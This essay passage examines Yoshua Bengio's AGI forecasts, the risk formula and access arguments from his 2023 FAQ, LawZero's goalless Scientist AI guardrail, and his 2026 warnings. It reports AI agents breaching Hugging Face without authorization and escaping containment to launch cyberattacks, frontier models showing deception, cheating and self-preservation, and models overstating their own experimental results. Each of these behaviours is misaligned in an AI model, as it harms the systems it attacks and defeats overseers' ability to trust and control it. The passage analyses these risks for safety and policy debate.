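In the same interview he questioned whether human-level AI would arrive at any particular time, saying "It's not a moment." He said AI was already far better than people in some ways and like a child in others, and he thought it unlikely ever to match human abilities across the board. He suggested that AGI had been a useful concept when it was far away, but that people should now track specific skills, above all the ability to do AI research. This makes his 2023 forecast harder to score, but not impossible, because the Senate definition requires parity on *most* cognitive tasks, which an uneven system could reach.

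By the fall of 2026, Bengio was talking as though much of what he feared had begun. In September he told AFP that "people like me have been expecting this for a long time" (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). OpenAI had by then disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had breached the platform Hugging Face without authorization in July. In November, CBS News described him as worried that society isn't ready for what is coming (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

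### The forecasts and evidence of 2026

Other people's forecasts still differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, compared with the about 87% that Bengio's range implies for his easier target. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had a median of 2047.

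Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise run by the AI Futures Project expected much faster progress. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their predictions of 2025 benchmark scores were about right, which gives their timeline some credibility, though predicting benchmarks a year ahead is much easier than predicting when AI will surpass humans at every cognitive task.

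Google DeepMind's founders have moved toward the early end too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis put human-level AGI five to ten years away, according to Fortune. By October he expected it within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'*. On 25 November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg (2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Bengio's range doesn't begin until 2028, and the log-normal version of his forecast gives only a 2.5% chance by then. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, since "Minimal AGI" may be a lower standard than Bengio's. But if Legg's standard is close to the Senate definition, one of the forecasts is badly wrong.

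The strongest evidence for the early end of the range comes from mathematics. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 27 to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Within about three years, AI was settling long-standing problems in theoretical computer science, a heavily mathematical field. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. In November, a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run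 (The Quantum Insider, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

A forecaster who had expected this around 2050 should shorten other estimates too, but how much depends on whether mathematics is typical. It probably isn't, because a computer can check a proof, which lets a system make a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most cognitive work is closer to the open-ended kind. Their main argument is that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. Bengio's definition is about capability, which they expect to keep improving quickly, so this argument doesn't count against his range, though it is sometimes taken as a case for long timelines.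 Human-level AI could arrive on his schedule and still take decades to change most workplaces.

A better reason to expect delay comes from AI research, the skill Bengio singled out in January. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't been exposed to. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one. This is only one task, and because the gain from a training method can be measured, the approach that worked for mathematics may eventually work here too. For now, the result is evidence against the runaway acceleration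 that would bring human-level AI before 2028.

AI also still makes mistakes that people don't. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that some model had gotten wrong. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but only 86% on average when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Because the researchers looked for questions that models fail, the test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. But a model that gets even 3 in 100 easy questions wrong is hard to trust with a month of unsupervised work, which is the sort of ability that Bengio's METR extrapolation was about.

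The evidence favors the earlier half of Bengio's range over the later half, and it makes the lower bound look less secure than the upper one. One could argue that the lower bound has already failed. If a system that settles long-open problems and gets 97% on easy questions meets the Senate definition, then human-level AI arrived by 2026. The log-normal version of Bengio's forecast put the chance of that at about one in 230. The failures at inventing methods and at being consistently right are good reasons to say it hasn't arrived. But the Senate definition includes no test, and a reader who gives the proofs more weight could reasonably disagree.

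## How did the shorter estimate lead him to AI safety work?

Bengio accepted the central argument for worrying about advanced AI several years before he acted on it. He read a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of the danger to humanity of losing control of superhuman AI. In August 2023, Bengio wrote that he had understood this intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for his career. He thought such dangers would become relevant "only in a distant future", so he kept trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning.

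The long timeline also supported his other reasons for not worrying. If human-level AI was decades or centuries away, society would enjoy many of AI's benefits before it became dangerous. Future systems would probably be too different from current ones for anyone to design safety measures yet. And the programs in his own lab were too incompetent to feel threatening. These reasons weakened once he thought human-level AI might be five years away and might resemble ChatGPT.

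He had already worked on AI's social effects. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and later led an international working group on responsible AI. But he had thought modest adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, would be enough.

### Was it really the timeline?

Bengio knew Russell's argument throughout the period from 2019 to 2023, but he didn't change course while he thought human-level AI was far away. He did so within months of deciding it might be near. This is decent evidence that the timeline mattered, but ChatGPT changed several of his other beliefs at the same time, and his first public step wasn't mainly about losing control of AI.

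Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. In explaining why, he worried most about what people would do with the technology. Machines could now pass for humans in conversation, so people could use them for political manipulation, and more powerful tools could concentrate power in a few individuals, companies or countries. He also feared that competition after ChatGPT would push companies to rush and to give up their habits of openness. None of these dangers depends on when human-level AI arrives, and he wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous.

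He did bring up timing in that post, though, giving the "unexpected acceleration" of AI as his reason for signing. He also wrote that risks become more uncertain the further away they are, and he distanced himself from much of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. The skeptic in his June FAQ went further and proposed ignoring extinction because it was so uncertain. Bengio replied that the size of a harm matters as well as its probability, and that an uncertain scenario isn't necessarily an unlikely one.

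He had also started reading more about AI safety, and reached a conclusion he called critically important: "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". This was just as true in 2019, but he seems to have needed both this belief and the shorter timeline to change his research. He could leave the problem to others if there was a century to solve it, but not if there were perhaps five years. If he had shortened his timeline but thought the control problem was solved, he would probably have kept his focus on misuse and concentrated power.

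The old timeline may have been partly an excuse. In an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning" and had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were "a remote problem" that others would fix in time. If so, his wish to continue his work helped produce the long timeline, and the timeline wasn't an independent reason to continue. He had a motive to stress this in 2026, because he was trying to persuade people who might be making the same mistake. But he had already written in 2023 that he used to look the other way, so he didn't make up the admission for the letter.

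### What a date does to the risk

The formula in the June FAQ shows how much a date could matter to him:

Risk = P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

A stands for affordable superhuman AI within ten years, B for deliberate catastrophic misuse, C for dangerous misalignment and D for existing defences that work.

Suppose P(B) and P(C) are both 0.5 and P(D) is 0.6. These values are illustrative, not Bengio's. The chance that at least one of B and C happens is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the chance that the defences fail is 0.4, so the risk given A is 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%. If P(A) is 0.5, the overall risk is 15%. If P(A) is 0.05, it is 1.5%.

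The higher value of P(A) is roughly what his new range implies if its median is ten years, though it should be somewhat lower because A also requires the AI to be affordable. The lower value is higher than his old range of 20 to 100 years suggests, since arrival within ten years fell well outside that range. So someone who adopted Bengio's new timeline could become at least ten times as worried without changing their views about human malice, alignment or society's defences.

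The formula assumes that B and C are independent once A has happened, which is probably false because careless distribution of powerful AI would make both more likely. The 15% would fall to 10% if they always happened together, since the chance of at least one would then be 0.5, and would rise to 20% if they never happened together. With these inputs, the result depends much less on this assumption than on the date.

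Access affects the risk even more than the date does. Bengio noted in the FAQ that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. Suppose that everyone with access is equally likely to cause B, independently of everyone else, and that P(B) is 0.5. With a thousandth as many people, P(B) falls to about 0.0007. If P(C) falls in the same way, the overall risk drops from 15% to about 0.03%. The actual reduction could differ, because the people who keep access might be unusually powerful or reckless, or someone might steal the model. But the example helps explain why Bengio, having concluded that superhuman AI might be near, put so much effort into arguing about who should be allowed to build and use it.

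### Acting before the date is certain

Bengio's case for acting early depends on how long society needs to prepare, which he told the Senate would probably be much longer than five years. If so, the chance that human-level AI arrives before the preparations are finished matters more than its most likely arrival date.

Suppose preparation takes ten years. On the log-normal version of his August 2023 range, the chance that human-level AI arrives before preparation is finished is 50% if governments start immediately and about 83% if they wait five years. If we treat his old range of 20 to 100 years as a 95% interval of the same shape, the chance is below 1% in both cases. The shorter estimate therefore made a five-year delay much riskier, even though human-level AI probably wouldn't arrive during the delay itself.

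In his August post, Bengio used a 1939 disagreement between two physicists to illustrate how a scientist's caution differs from a decision-maker's. Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and that the conservative thing was to play this down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions.

Szilard is also an example of how precautions can backfire. He drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to take atomic bombs seriously. A short timeline is a reason to prepare, but governments that believe a dangerous technology is coming soon may try to build it first. Bengio warned the Senate forum about this danger in December 2023, writing that "we must not precipitate an AI race" while the control problem remains unsolved.

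Another objection is that talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI already does and the people who suffer it. In the FAQ, Bengio called this a very important point but denied that anyone has to choose between present and future harms. He wrote that the droughts climate change already causes are no reason to ignore future sea level rise. He also thought publicity about extinction was speeding up political debate about AI in general, and that audits, oversight and tests would help with both present and future harms.

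He's right that some measures overlap. An independent audit can look for racial bias in a lending system as well as for dangerous abilities in a frontier model. But a licence that applies only to the most powerful models does nothing for someone whose bank uses a small, biased one. Legislators' time is limited, so more attention to AI doesn't guarantee more attention to present harms. Bengio cited recent declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak as evidence that this attention was helping. The declarations showed that leaders were interested, but they weren't regulation.

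### From the Senate to LawZero

In his July 2023 testimony, Bengio named four factors that governments could influence to prevent major harm, which match the formula fairly well. Limiting AI's *raw intellectual power* could delay A, and limiting *access* would make B and C less likely. Work on *misalignment* reduces C. Restricting AI's *scope of actions* (its ability to affect the world) improves the odds that society's defences hold.

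He asked for regulation with mandatory independent audits and criminal penalties, a large increase in safety research, and a network of secure laboratories in several countries to develop defences against rogue AI. He wanted spending on the scale of the space program. In more detail, he suggested licensing people and companies with access to highly capable systems, and registering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He also suggested strict requirements or bans for advanced AIs that might develop their own goals, such as those trained by reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence that they were safe. This could have delayed the reasoning models that followed a year later.

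Bengio gave timing as a reason most explicitly in December 2023, when he told the Senate forum that governments had to act right away because companies "may develop AGI soon" and because solutions would take time to develop and put in place. He proposed treating a potentially dangerous AI like a new drug, requiring its developer to prove it safe. He also proposed giving regulators a one-way off-switch.

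He went on to chair the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews AI's capabilities, its risks and the available safeguards. When the second edition came out in early 2026, a year after the first, he told the AI publication Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*'The ball is in policymakers' hands'*, 2026). Some frontier models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which includes recognizing when they're being tested.

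The shorter timeline had turned Bengio toward safety, but when he founded LawZero two years later, in June 2025, he cited this kind of evidence from existing models more than any date. LawZero (2025) announced that it was responding to signs that frontier models were developing deception, self-preservation and misaligned goals. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio gave the same reason and added cheating, lying and hacking.

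LawZero was a bigger commitment for Bengio than testimony or reports. He planned to step down as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on it, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. Fortune (2025) reported that by its launch it had raised $30 million from philanthropic donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.

### A predictor without goals

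LawZero's main project is Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals. Bengio had sketched the idea in the June 2023 FAQ as an AI that would try only to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, though he admitted that "nobody knows how to reliably achieve this yet". The aim was close to that of the inference machine he and Hu had described three months earlier, so he was redirecting toward safety a line of research that had helped shorten his timeline.

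Scientist AI is meant to avoid a problem that Bengio traced, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, to how companies train their models. A model first learns to imitate human writing. People write in pursuit of goals, so the model picks up patterns that reflect those goals. Reinforcement learning then trains it to select actions for their effects. If the model is rewarded for human approval, flattery can score higher than truth. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays in operation, so a model can come to resist replacement without being asked to.

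LawZero wants to remove this incentive from training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's group, describes a Predictor trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given all the data. Its training would not depend on what happens after someone reads an answer. If an engineer asked whether a new AI agent was likely to copy itself onto other computers, a model trained for approval might give a reassuring answer because such answers scored well in training. The Predictor's training would not reward reassurance, which would remove that source of bias from its estimate.

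The training data would also separate claims from facts. A company's advertisement would enter the data as something the company said about its product. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that whether the product is safe would be a separate question, which the Predictor would answer from all the evidence. This should let it learn from human writing, including lies and propaganda, without adopting the writers' beliefs or aims.

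A prediction can still affect the world, for example when a forecast of a bank run causes one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the original proposal, suggests asking the system only counterfactual questions as one precaution. An operator might ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so that the answer couldn't influence the outcome.

Scientist AI could help with research, but LawZero also wants to use it as a guardrail for AI agents. For example, if an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will cause serious harm. Separate software blocks the patch if this estimate exceeds a threshold that people set in advance.

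Bengio had pointed out in the FAQ that anyone could write a program that uses a goalless AI's answers to pursue goals, as Auto-GPT had already done with ChatGPT. The 2026 paper's safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, and doesn't rule out its use as part of an agent. A safe design would therefore still need rules about who can use it and how. The argument also applies to a predictor that approximates the ideal well. A real one will be least reliable where there is little evidence, and there may be little evidence about the plans of an agent smarter than people.

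Scientist AI might also come too late to matter, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio's own forecast strengthens this objection, since he launched LawZero only about three years before the start of his 5-to-20-year range, with a design very different from what most leading companies were building. Companies were pouring money into agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck", as Fortune quoted him saying.

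In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in further funding from Canada and Germany, or about US$216 million according to the AFP story in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Riehl (2026) reported on the Canadian technology site BetaKit that LawZero would open a Berlin office and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. These plans partly carry out a proposal Bengio made to the Senate forum in 2023 for government-funded nonprofit labs spread across several democracies.

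It also complicates LawZero's independence. Riehl reported that LawZero chose a nonprofit structure to protect itself from both government and market pressure. In the same article, Canada's AI minister welcomed the investment as a way to build safe AI "on Canadian terms". Two governments are probably less likely than one to dictate the research, but their goals for it may still differ from Bengio's.

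### His appeals in 2026

On 23 September 2026, a week after the funding announcement, Bengio named three global threats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. His explanation of the pause letter had focused mainly on the first two. He could now illustrate the third with agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He called the dangers "real and imminent" but didn't forecast when human-level AI would arrive.

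He asked for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. Much of this repeated his 2023 proposals. He also called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for compulsory liability insurance, which would give companies a financial reason to reduce risks before an accident.

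Timing was still part of his argument, but he now talked more about how long society needed than about when human-level AI would come. "Society needs time", he told AFP the week before the speech. In his open letter of 8 October, he wrote that he did not expect sufficient regulation "in time", even though the companies were asking for it.

Bengio asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave the frontier companies. He argued that their work there wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He acknowledged that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders.

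This advice could make things worse. If the most cautious employees leave, less cautious ones will make more of the decisions, and fewer people inside will be willing to raise an alarm. The advice makes sense only if safety staff have little influence over what their companies build, or if they can achieve more elsewhere. Bengio believes they can, but he also has a stake in their decision. He wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked "time, and people like you".
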